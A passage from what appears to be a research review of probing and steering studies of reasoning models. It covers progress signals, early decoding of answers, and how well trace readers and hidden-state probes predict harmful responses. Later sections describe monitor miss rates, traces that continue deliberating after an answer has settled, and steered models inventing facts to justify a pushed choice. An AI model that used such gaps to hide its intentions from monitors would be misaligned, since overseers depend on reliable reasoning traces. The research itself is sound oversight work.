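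They also probed one preselected layer at nine points between tokens 50 and 300. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.561 to 0.615 and did not improve as the trace went on. A baseline using the model's next-token uncertainty and the amount of repetition in the text scored between 0.533 and 0.595. The probe led by 0.035 on average, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two performed equally well ($p = 0.063$).

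A problem's number in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, is a better predictor than the probe of whether a trace will finish. In the first run, 41 of the 87 unfinished traces came from the last five problems of an exam, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. Predicting that traces from those problems won't finish and all others will gives an AUROC of 0.66 without any hidden states. The probe may have detected a little of the same difficulty, which is consistent with its lack of improvement between tokens 50 and 300.

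How often traces fail to finish also depends on how the model selects each token. Oladri and colleagues had it always select the most probable one. DeepSeek advises against this for its R1 models because it can cause endless repetition, so some of the unfinished traces might have ended under normal settings.

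## Does pushing the progress signal make a model finish sooner?

Researchers have shortened responses by pushing hidden states along a progress direction, and some have lengthened them by pushing the other way. Shortening responses helps most clearly when a tight token limit would otherwise cut the model off before it answers. These experiments don't settle whether a model uses an estimate of its own progress to decide when to stop, partly because of where in the network the best-known experiment applies the push.

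### Adding the progress vector

Eisenstadt and colleagues fitted the thinking progress vector $\theta$ so that its product with a last-layer hidden state, $\bar p = \theta \cdot h$, predicts relative position in the trace. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the same vector to that hidden state at every token, $h_\alpha = h + \alpha\theta$. The prediction becomes

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \theta \cdot h + \alpha\,\theta\cdot\theta = \bar p + \alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

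Predicted progress therefore rises by the same amount, $\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, at every token. The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the length of $\theta$. If $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ were 0.002, an $\alpha$ of 100 would add 0.2, raising a prediction of 50% progress to 70%. This change in the probe's output follows from the algebra, so the experiment tests whether the text changes too.

In one example, eight people sit at a round table and three of them want to sit together. Treating the three as a block leaves six units, which have 5! = 120 distinct arrangements around the table. The block has 3! = 6 internal orders, so the answer is 720. Without steering, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B introduces the block, then repeatedly writes doubts such as "Wait, maybe I made a mistake", and is still reasoning after 2,048 tokens. With steering at $\alpha = 100$, the model reaches 720 and ends its reasoning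 after 806 tokens. The steered trace still includes a check of the argument.

In another, less reassuring example, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the problem is to find the fewest miles she can walk in February. Without steering, the model compares different starting days, as the problem requires, but doesn't finish within 2,048 tokens. With steering, it divides 28 by 3, rounds down to 9 walks and answers 36 miles after 259 tokens. The answer is right, but the reasoning leaves out the starting day.

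### Results by token budget

Eisenstadt and colleagues tested two models on 420 MATH-500 problems with limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They counted any answer the model put in the required box, even if the limit then cut off the rest of the response. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers, then the number of wrong ones (answered minus correct). Steering uses $\alpha = 100$.

| Model | Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
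|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | Neither | 36 / 2 | 154 / 2 | 278 / 2 |
| | Steering | 100 / 6 | 201 / 12 | 284 / 12 |
| | Instruction to be concise | 53 / 6 | 211 / 3 | 316 / 5 |
| | Both | 148 / 12 | 256 / 34 | 300 / 37 |
| Llama, 8B | Neither | 6 / 0 | 47 / 7 | 112 / 10 |
| | Steering | 26 / 4 | 70 / 7 | 102 / 11 |
| | Instruction to be concise | 50 / 5 | 107 / 10 | 153 / 19 |
| | Both | 91 / 27 | 124 / 46 | 142 / 50 |

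At 512 tokens, steering raises the 32B model's correct answers from 36 to 100. The unsteered model answers only 38 problems within that limit, so nearly all of the gain comes from reaching an answer in time. At 2,048 tokens, correct answers rise from 278 to 284, which could easily be chance. Telling the model to be concise gives 316 and needs no access to hidden states. Taking the shortest of five ordinary samples gives 294, with about five times the compute. On 300 GSM8K problems, the gain from steering shrinks from 24 correct answers at 512 tokens to none at 1,024.

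The paper's table supports its claim that the error rate "remains unchanged" at small budgets, but not its claim that larger budgets generally show no increase. At 512 tokens, 5.3% of the 32B model's answers are wrong without steering and 5.7% with it. At 2,048 tokens, steering raises the number of wrong answers from 2 to 12, or from 0.7% to 4.1% of the answers given. Adding steering to the instruction raises it from 5 to 37, or from 1.6% to 11.0%.

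Some of this increase may be harmless, because a steered model answers more problems within the limit and the additional ones are probably harder. But that can't explain the combined result at 2,048 tokens, where correct answers fall from 316 to 300. With steering added, the model failed to solve at least 16 problems that it had solved with the instruction alone.

Steering reduces the 8B model's accuracy in a similar way. At 2,048 tokens, steering alone lowers correct answers from 112 to 102, while wrong answers go from 10 to 11. Adding steering to the instruction lowers correct answers from 153 to 142 and raises wrong ones from 19 to 50. These counts are less reliable than the larger model's because the 8B model often leaves out the box. Without steering, it finished 273 responses within the limit but gave only 122 answers that counted. The published GSM8K results also list 34 correct answers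 out of 26 for the 32B model, which is impossible.

Steering made some of the 8B model's responses much shorter, but others ran past 1,024 tokens when they would probably have ended sooner without it. Out of 300 responses on GSM8K, with the instruction in place, steering raised the number that ended within 256 tokens from 13 to 70 but lowered the number that ended within 1,024 tokens from 273 to 211.

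This complicates the paper's main efficiency result, a fall in average length from about 500 tokens to under 350 in the same setting. If the counts at the three limits describe the same responses, an average that included the 89 unfinished ones would have to exceed 450 tokens. The reported average probably covers only finished responses, in which case it fell partly because more of the long responses were excluded.

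### What a last-layer intervention can show

Eisenstadt and colleagues take the shorter traces as evidence that the progress vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. A simpler explanation follows from where they add the vector. The derivation below is not in their paper, but it assumes only the standard design of these models.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$. The result is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these to probabilities. With $N$ for the normalization, the ordinary scores are $z = W_U N(h)$. If the progress vector enters after the normalization, the new scores are

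$$z' = W_U\big(N(h) + \alpha\theta\big) = z + \alpha W_U\theta.$$

The added term is a fixed list of bonuses and penalties, the same for every question, trace and position. For example, if it adds 1 to the score of the marker that ends the reasoning and subtracts 1 from the score of "Wait", the odds of the marker against "Wait" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, at every token. Adding the same list directly to the scores would produce the same text without changing any hidden state.

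If the vector enters before the normalization, the result is slightly more complicated. Llama and Qwen models divide the hidden state by its root mean square, $r(h)$, and multiply each number by a learned constant from a vector $g$. The scores become

$$z' = \frac{r(h)}{r(h+\alpha\theta)}\,z + \frac{\alpha}{r(h+\alpha\theta)}\,W_U(g\odot\theta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The bonuses now vary in overall strength from token to token, but their proportions stay fixed. The original scores also shrink or grow together, which has the same effect as making the model's choice of tokens more or less random.

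Eisenstadt and colleagues add the vector "past all attention layers." This most naturally means adding it to the last layer's output, since they fitted the vector to that output. Read literally, the phrase could also mean a point just before the last MLP, where the vector could affect what the MLP computes. The paper also doesn't specify whether the vector is added before or after the normalization.

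Eisenstadt and colleagues explain on the project page that they chose this point to isolate the effect to a single token. The choice does isolate it, because attention at later tokens reads stored values that the change doesn't affect. For the same reason, no layer receives the raised progress value, so any part of the network that uses an estimate of progress still uses the original one. Steering can influence the rest of the reasoning only through the tokens it has already changed.

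A model with no progress estimate could therefore also produce shorter traces, if $\theta$ favors tokens that are common late in a trace and penalizes those that prolong it. This is plausible because a last-layer hidden state largely determines the next token, so a vector that separates late states from early ones is likely to separate the tokens that follow them. A quick check would be to multiply $\theta$ by $W_U$ and list the tokens it favors most.

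Experiments on other steering vectors show that a last-layer bias can substantially improve a model's accuracy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at one layer so that a model would solve more mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Placing "To" after the prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

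Sinii and colleagues found that moving the vector back one layer, to just before the final layer, made it work partly through that layer's MLP as well as by shifting the scores directly. They trained these vectors for accuracy rather than fitting them to progress, but either kind needs at least one layer after it for the model to process it.

### Steering before the last layer

Sheng and colleagues averaged their four difference vectors between harder and easier MATH problems, then added or subtracted the average at every layer and every position. Subtracting it generally shortened the reasoning traces, and adding it usually lengthened them. The final answers after the traces hardly changed in length.

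How much accuracy fell depended on the questions. On MMLU (general-knowledge questions) and the easiest MATH problems, traces became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the weakest negative setting shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces from an average of 5,881 tokens to 4,696 and lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 44.7%. The strongest setting cut the average to 266 tokens and accuracy to 17.4%. Shortening also made this model less accurate at predicting a program's output, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost no accuracy on that test at the weakest setting.

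The vector's effect on trace length isn't always monotonic. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GPQA-Diamond, strong steering in either direction shortened the traces. Because the vector is derived from hard and easy problems, subtracting it may also make later layers process a hard question as an easy one, so the model stops early. Steering would then still causally affect when the model stops, but the vector would represent the question's difficulty rather than how much work remains.

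Sheng and colleagues examined whether changes in the score of the marker that ends the reasoning explain the effect of steering. Negative steering raised this score and positive steering lowered it. Both changes were much larger than those for randomly chosen tokens. They then multiplied the marker's score by a constant, without steering. A factor of 0.8 produced very long traces and almost no correct answers in every model. A factor of 2 changed little in four of the five models, but in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it cut accuracy from 92% to 56%. They conclude that the change in the marker's score is a result of planning rather than its cause.

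But multiplying a score doesn't reproduce what steering does. Doubling a score of 20 adds 20, while doubling a score of −5 subtracts 5, so the same factor can make the marker more likely at one token and less likely at another. A last-layer vector added after normalization changes the marker's score by a fixed amount, and it changes the scores of all other tokens as well. The test therefore shows only that one crude way of editing one score fails, and a fixed set of bonuses might still shorten traces as well as steering does.

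Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the direction of their remaining-length probe. They tested steering at three of the model's 32 layers on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The steering vector had a fixed norm of $|\alpha|$, and a positive $\alpha$ should lengthen the response. The table shows typical response length relative to no steering.

| Layer | $\alpha=-8$ | $\alpha=-4$ | $\alpha=+4$ | $\alpha=+8$ |
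|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.98 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3.25 | 4.77 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

Steering gives usable control over response length only at layer 24. As $\alpha$ increases from $-8$ to $+8$, average length rises steadily from 155 to 283 tokens (227 without steering), and at most 2.1% of responses reach the 1,024-token limit. A small positive push shortens responses at layer 8, while the same push at layer 16 makes 67% of them reach the limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and its range of $\alpha$ after seeing these results.

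They did not measure whether the steered answers were correct, so the shorter responses may have skipped necessary steps. As a rough check on quality, they measured the probability that the unsteered model assigned to the steered text. Within the chosen range at layer 24, the steered text was somewhat less probable than normal text. At layer 8, the very short responses at $\alpha = -8$ were far less probable, which suggests that the model had broken down rather than become concise.

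These experiments also had no random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to the remaining-length direction and how much any push of the same size would cause. The steady change in opposite directions at layer 24 makes a purely general disturbance less likely. But layer 24 is late enough for a token bias to matter, because some of the added vector can pass straight through to the final token scores.

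A direction that points toward the end of the response can have the same problem. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and put another marker before the final answer. They subtracted the hidden states just before each step label from the state just before the answer marker, then averaged the differences. Adding this average in the middle or last five layers shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.

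This direction comes from comparing states just before the answer marker with states just before another "Step", so part of it probably just makes the answer marker more likely than another "Step". That effect alone could change the number of steps. Sun and colleagues also found that strengths above about 0.8 made the model repeat step content without making progress. Longer output is therefore weak evidence of longer reasoning unless someone checks that the model isn't looping.

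Rufail and colleagues disabled the attention heads that contributed most to the progress helix's one-cycle wave, and responses became significantly longer. This goes further than adding a vector because it removes something the model normally computes. If the model uses those heads to track its progress, losing them could well delay the end. But attention heads often have several functions, so responses might also have grown longer because the model lost other useful information. Disabling the same number of other heads with similar effects on the hidden state would help separate these explanations.

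They also moved hidden states onto a version of the helix scaled by a speed factor $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$ changed the output length, and accuracy peaked at $\gamma = 0.85$. Replacing the natural path with an artificial helix of constant speed caused the reasoning to collapse. They attribute this collapse to numerical information in the same part of the hidden state. This makes the length results harder to interpret, because an intervention that overwrites numbers along with position may change length by disrupting the arithmetic.

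### What would count as causal evidence

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to the necessary controls in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, which studies backtracking, when a model abandons one approach for another. They built a vector from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states several tokens before it backtracked. Adding this vector at layer 10 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the effect was much stronger than with random noise, the average hidden state, or vectors built from other kinds of reasoning step.

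Noise still noticeably affected how often the model wrote "Wait". Because backtracking usually adds tokens, this is a good reason to include a random-direction control in any steering study of length. Ward and colleagues also multiplied their vector by $W_U$ and found no significant direct increase in the logits for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did increase those logits, but were less effective at inducing backtracking. If a progress vector passed the same tests, it would be much harder to argue that it only favors certain words.

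Even then, steering would show only that the model can respond to the direction. Merzouk and colleagues point out that to show the model normally uses it, researchers would have to change the activity that occurs without steering. One way is to hold the progress component of each hidden state at its average value while the model writes. If the model uses that component, this should make it worse at stopping at a suitable point, and holding the component along a random direction at its average should have less effect. Finding no change would leave the question open.

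Another way to push the signal is to copy the progress component from a late point in one trace into an early point in another, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. This should be done in a middle layer, so that later layers can use the new value. The trace should also shorten by roughly the amount the new estimate implies. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens and the probe puts its progress at 0.5, which implies another 1,000. Raising the estimate to 0.7 implies a total of about 1,430, so only about 430 should remain. An edit that just made concluding words more likely would also shorten the trace, but there is no reason the remaining length would match the estimate across traces of different lengths.

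Such a test has to keep the amount of work left the same. If the copied component also encodes the question's difficulty or part of its solution, the model may stop early for those reasons. Using two traces on the same question, cut where their forced answers agree but their remaining lengths differ, would remove much of this problem. None of the steering experiments above makes that comparison.

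## How early can the final answer be read?

Progress probes estimate when a trace will end. Other probes predict which answer the model will give, and on easy questions they can often do this from the start of the trace. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows performative, meaning that the text continues as if the question were open although the final answer can already be decoded with high confidence. They say the model "knows" its answer in such cases, a claim that needs testing because an early prediction can succeed for several reasons.

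### Three readers of a partial trace

Boppana and colleagues studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, where most questions take several steps. They cut each reasoning trace after successive paragraphs and predicted the model's final choice in three ways.

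The attention probe reads the hidden states of all tokens up to the cut, including those of the question. The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU traces cut at random points and report the best layer. They applied the same probes to GPQA without retraining, and fine-tuning on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference. The forced answer needs no training. The third method uses a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as a monitor, which is given only the question, the options and the text so far. It outputs the option that the text so far favors, or "N/A" if the text doesn't visibly favor one.

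One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 writes that it needs to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times. The probe gives option B a probability of more than 90% throughout. In another example, about the output of a Python 3 command, R1 first favors the answer that would be right in Python 2. R1 mentions the difference between the versions at step 38, and the probe's prediction changes at about the same point.

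### Why one token is not enough

The attention probe far outperformed a linear probe that reads one token at a time, probably because the model doesn't store its answer at every token. It doesn't need to, because attention can retrieve the information from whichever earlier tokens hold it, and an attention probe can do the same.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found a similar gap when they predicted whether seven reasoning models would give harmful responses. Their main probe transforms each hidden state into a vector $z_i$ and keeps the largest value so far in each dimension,

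$$\bar z_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i,$$

before it makes a prediction at token $t$. On average, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, and one that averaged over tokens reached 0.913. A probe on the last token alone reached 0.720, and its output jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

However, single-token probes can work well at a fixed position. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression on the hidden state just before the first token of the trace to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three.

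The AUROC then dropped about 5% of the way into the trace and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the drop may also come from the choice of token. Just before the trace begins, the probe reads the same kind of token in every example, while 5% of the way in, it reads whatever word happens to be there. A pooled probe on the same traces would help separate these explanations.

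A disadvantage of pooling is that a prediction made late in the trace may rest on much earlier tokens, so it summarizes everything up to the cut rather than the model's state at the cut. If the model's leading answer changed without the text showing it, the probe could continue to predict the old answer for some time.

### Measuring performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues describe performativity informally as the gap in accuracy between the probe and the monitor. The number they report is the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves, averaged over the trace. Let $P(x)$ and $M(x)$ be the accuracy of the probe and the monitor after a fraction $x$ of the trace. The average slope of a curve is its value at the end minus its value at the start, so the measure is approximately

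$$\big|\,[P(1)-P(0)] - [M(1)-M(0)]\,\big|.$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. The measure is then $|0.10 - 0.55| = 0.45$, which is how much the gap between them shrank. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
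| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between MMLU and GPQA is very large. Forced answers involve no training and give the same contrast, so it doesn't come from training the probes only on MMLU. The contrast is smaller for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA score is still about half its MMLU score.

A score near zero means only that the gap between the probe and the monitor stayed about the same size. The score would be zero even if the probe led by 30 points throughout. R1's GPQA traces contain some early information about the answer. At the start of reasoning, the probe, the forced answer or both matched the final choice about 60% of the time, whereas at least one of two independent random guesses would match it 44% of the time.

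The gap is also wider because the monitor was told not to solve the question and to return "N/A" rather than guess too early. On an easy question, a capable reader could predict R1's answer without any trace, just by working out the right one. Ruling this out was reasonable because the aim was to measure what the text reveals about R1's choice, but the result doesn't show that an outside observer couldn't predict the answer.

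### Model size

In larger models, the final answer is easier to predict early in the trace. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU was 55%, 64%, 72% and 73% for the distilled versions of R1 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for smaller models, especially early in the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that weaker models have to do more actual reasoning to answer the same question.

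This is plausible, since a large model can recall more facts directly, but the models differ in more than size. The smaller models learned from R1's written reasoning without going through R1's own training. Their probes also used different training settings, and for the 14B and 32B models the probes failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. The differences among the middle three models may therefore reflect the probes as much as the models. R1's gap to the monitor was also large at first but closed faster than the smaller models' gaps.

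### Backtracking and changes of prediction

If a model has already settled on its answer, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of turning point in each trace: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at 90% or higher throughout. For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces met this condition.

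R1's confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step, 44% of the rate in its other traces (0.045). For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These rates don't support Boppana and colleagues' claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Turning points are therefore evidence of uncertainty, but weak evidence in any single case.

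Question difficulty could explain much of the association. A hard question can both lower the probe's confidence and make the model more likely to change course, even if no particular "wait" marks a change in the hidden states. To test the link more directly, the researchers checked whether turning points occurred within ten steps of a probe shift, which they defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between consecutive steps.

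Reconsiderations in the text showed no consistent timing relative to probe shifts. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a probe shift as in windows without one, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of probe shifts and appeared in 35% of the other windows, while on GPQA reconsiderations were less common after probe shifts. The results also changed substantially with other window lengths and thresholds. The Python example, in which text and probe change together, is therefore not typical of the traces.

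### A guess made without reasoning

The answer a probe reads early may simply be the one the model would give if it had to answer immediately. Making the model answer at the start of the trace reveals that guess. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed at the start of R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer matched the final choice more often, so the probe doesn't seem to add much to R1's immediate guess there. On GPT-OSS, the probe was right more often than the forced answer, so its success may involve more than the model's immediate guess.

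Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared the accuracy of five ordinary chat models on two-answer questions, with and without reasoning. Their probe subtracts the average hidden state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers, and scores a new state by how closely it points in the resulting direction. They apply it at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

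| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging social behavior | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging claims about sports | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

In all five models, the probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most overall. This would be expected if the probe detects an initial guess that reasoning sometimes changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations.

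The anachronism result doesn't fit as well. Reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points, so it must have changed the answer on at least 12% of questions, yet the probe ranked the final answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. One possible explanation is that the model favors one answer too much when it responds directly. The probe can still rank the final answers perfectly if the threshold between "no" and "yes" differs between the two prompts.

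Reasoning can still be useful when a model's initial guess is good. If a probe's 90% confidence is well calibrated, about one in ten traces with that score will end in a different answer. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that continuing to reason while confident may be rational if only accuracy matters. They also say that "performative" does not imply deception.

### The answer or the next word

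A probe trained to predict a model's final answer learns what the model will say, whether or not it is correct. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, their attention probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

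Han and colleagues point out that a probe might also predict the final answer by detecting the word the model is about to write. Just before a model writes an option's name, its hidden state has to contain what is needed to produce that name, and that option may be the final answer. In one experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic logic puzzles, a single-token probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer rose from 18%, which is chance, at 16 tokens before the answer's name to 39% at four tokens and 86% at one.

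To separate the two signals, the researchers looked at tokens just before the model named a wrong candidate, in responses that later reached the right answer. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer. On 353 such tokens, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The second probe could detect a weak artificial answer signal, scoring 31.7% when the researchers added one to the hidden states, but it could still have missed an answer that the model encodes differently.

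An exploratory intervention is consistent with this. The researchers replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% after a swap with a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, so the swap could change which name the model wrote next without changing its conclusion.

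This doesn't explain away Boppana and colleagues' result, because the pattern reversed in a setting much closer to theirs. Han and colleagues compared probes on Qwen3-8B's MMLU traces at all tokens where the next option named differed from the final answer. The attention probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the upcoming option beat its own by 23. Even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 40 points.

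The two experiments differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of tokens, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. A matched comparison failed because the probes for the upcoming candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles.

Han and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU, with a probe that pooled only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final option 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% from always choosing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe for the same model averaged 64% over the whole trace. Han and colleagues' probe may have missed the tokens that contain the early answer because its window didn't extend back to the question. One of their controls also failed, so the experiment is not strong evidence against early decoding.

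### Changing an early decision

Steering offers some evidence that the early signal influences what the model does. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average hidden state before traces with a tool call and subtracted the average before traces without one. During generation, they added the resulting vector to encourage tool calls or subtracted it to discourage them. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector of similar size for an unrelated true-or-false decision flipped none.

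In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it can't play music. With steering, it writes in its trace that the tool only adjusts the volume, then that the right action is to set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify the new reasoning in 58 cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on one of the benchmarks. In 53 of them, the trace contained invented facts, values or user intentions.

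The experiment shows that applying a tool-call direction can change the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the direction throughout generation, so it could have acted on the reasoning or directly on the token that starts a tool call. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt and acknowledge the same problem. Their steering often flipped the chat models' answers but had little success in the one reasoning model they tried, even though a probe could partly predict that model's answers.

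The tool-call decision may also be unusually easy to predict from the prompt. If the prompt offers no suitable tool, the right decision takes little reasoning. A text classifier trained only on the prompts would show how much of the early signal comes from such cues. To test whether the model decides before the trace begins, researchers could apply the vector only at the last token before the trace.

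### Answers that take reasoning to build

On arithmetic problems, small models usually can't give the right answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two ordinary chat models write solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, stopping them after each step to force an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Full solution |
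|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

After the first step, the models answered about 4% as many problems correctly as they did at the end. These problems require a numerical answer, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a four-option question. The averages rise gradually, but a single solution may have a commitment boundary, one step at which the model's confidence in its forced answer jumps.

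Garcia forced the models to answer rather than probing their hidden states, so the states could have contained information that the models failed to use when stopped. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* provides some evidence for this. It inserts hidden states from a chain of thought into a prompt that asks for a direct answer to the same question. On average over 25 tasks, 17% of the inserted states led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer, and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it.

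For each question, the researchers then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the direction of the result. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, higher than with a full chain of thought (69% and 77%). The models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with roughly 200 with a chain of thought.

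The researchers used the answer key to decide which states had worked, so these numbers don't show that the model had the answers from the start. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", this procedure selects states that make the model output "yes", wherever they occur in the chain. When the researchers used the average of the unsuccessful states instead, accuracy fell to 9% and 16%, well below direct answering. This suggests that the averages contain information about particular answers.

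Using a direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement, and neither did trying to predict the direction from the prompt. The states also came from the whole chain, including tokens near the final answer, so the experiment does not show how early the useful information appears.

Forced answers can also mislead in the opposite way, by echoing an answer already in the text. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated the wrong answer 98% of the time, Qwen3-14B 48%, and Qwen 2.5 32B 1%. If someone cut the invented trace about numbers divisible by 2 or 5 just after it stated 70, a small model might answer 70 only because it was the last answer in the text.

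### What a reader of the trace can conclude

People and monitoring models often read a trace to find out what a model intends to do or why it chose an answer. The evidence for caution is strongest on easy questions. A model may keep comparing options in its trace after it has settled on one, and a stated doubt is only a weak sign of uncertainty. Standard training for reasoning models mainly rewards correct final answers, so it does little to encourage them to reveal an early preference in the text.

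A trace is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. R1's GPQA traces and Garcia's arithmetic solutions are closer to this case, although neither proves that the written steps are complete. The reasons given in a trace need separate checking, because the steering experiments show that a model can write a plausible justification for a choice that researchers pushed it to make. These experiments don't show how often this happens in normal use, without such interference.

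Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether a monitor can predict a harmful response before the model gives it. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning trace and the response differed in harmfulness. Language models that read the traces predicted harmful responses with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. Pooled probes trained on the models' own responses reached 0.93 to 0.97.

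Those probes had an advantage because the same classifier labeled both their training data and the test responses. But probes trained with labels from existing datasets still reached 0.90 to 0.95 with average pooling, so the hidden states probably add useful information for this purpose.

How early a warning is possible depends on what is being predicted. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used changes in the probe's output over time as input to a second classifier. This classifier came close to its best performance on mathematical errors after 5% of the trace, while its predictions of harmful responses kept improving as the trace went on. An early warning about a mathematical error may only mean that the question is hard, since the model has had little time to make a specific mistake.

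Hidden-state monitors also miss many of the cases where they would be most useful. When the trace and the response did not match, the probes caught roughly 40% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. If 50 of 1,000 responses were harmful after a harmless-looking trace and the other 950 were harmless, a monitor with those rates would catch about 20 of the harmful responses, miss 30 and raise about 48 false alarms.

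## Does reasoning still matter after the answer has settled?

Probes and forced answers reveal the final answer from the start mainly on easy questions. On harder ones, the forced answer changes before it settles, and the text after that point often looks like further deliberation. Cutting this later text usually leaves the answer unchanged, but the text may still have an effect.

### Locating the commitment boundary

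The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had the model answer after each sentence of its chain of thought. They reasoned that if further sentences no longer changed the answer, the model was writing them after its conclusion was fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this idea to the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the logic puzzle set ZebraLogic.

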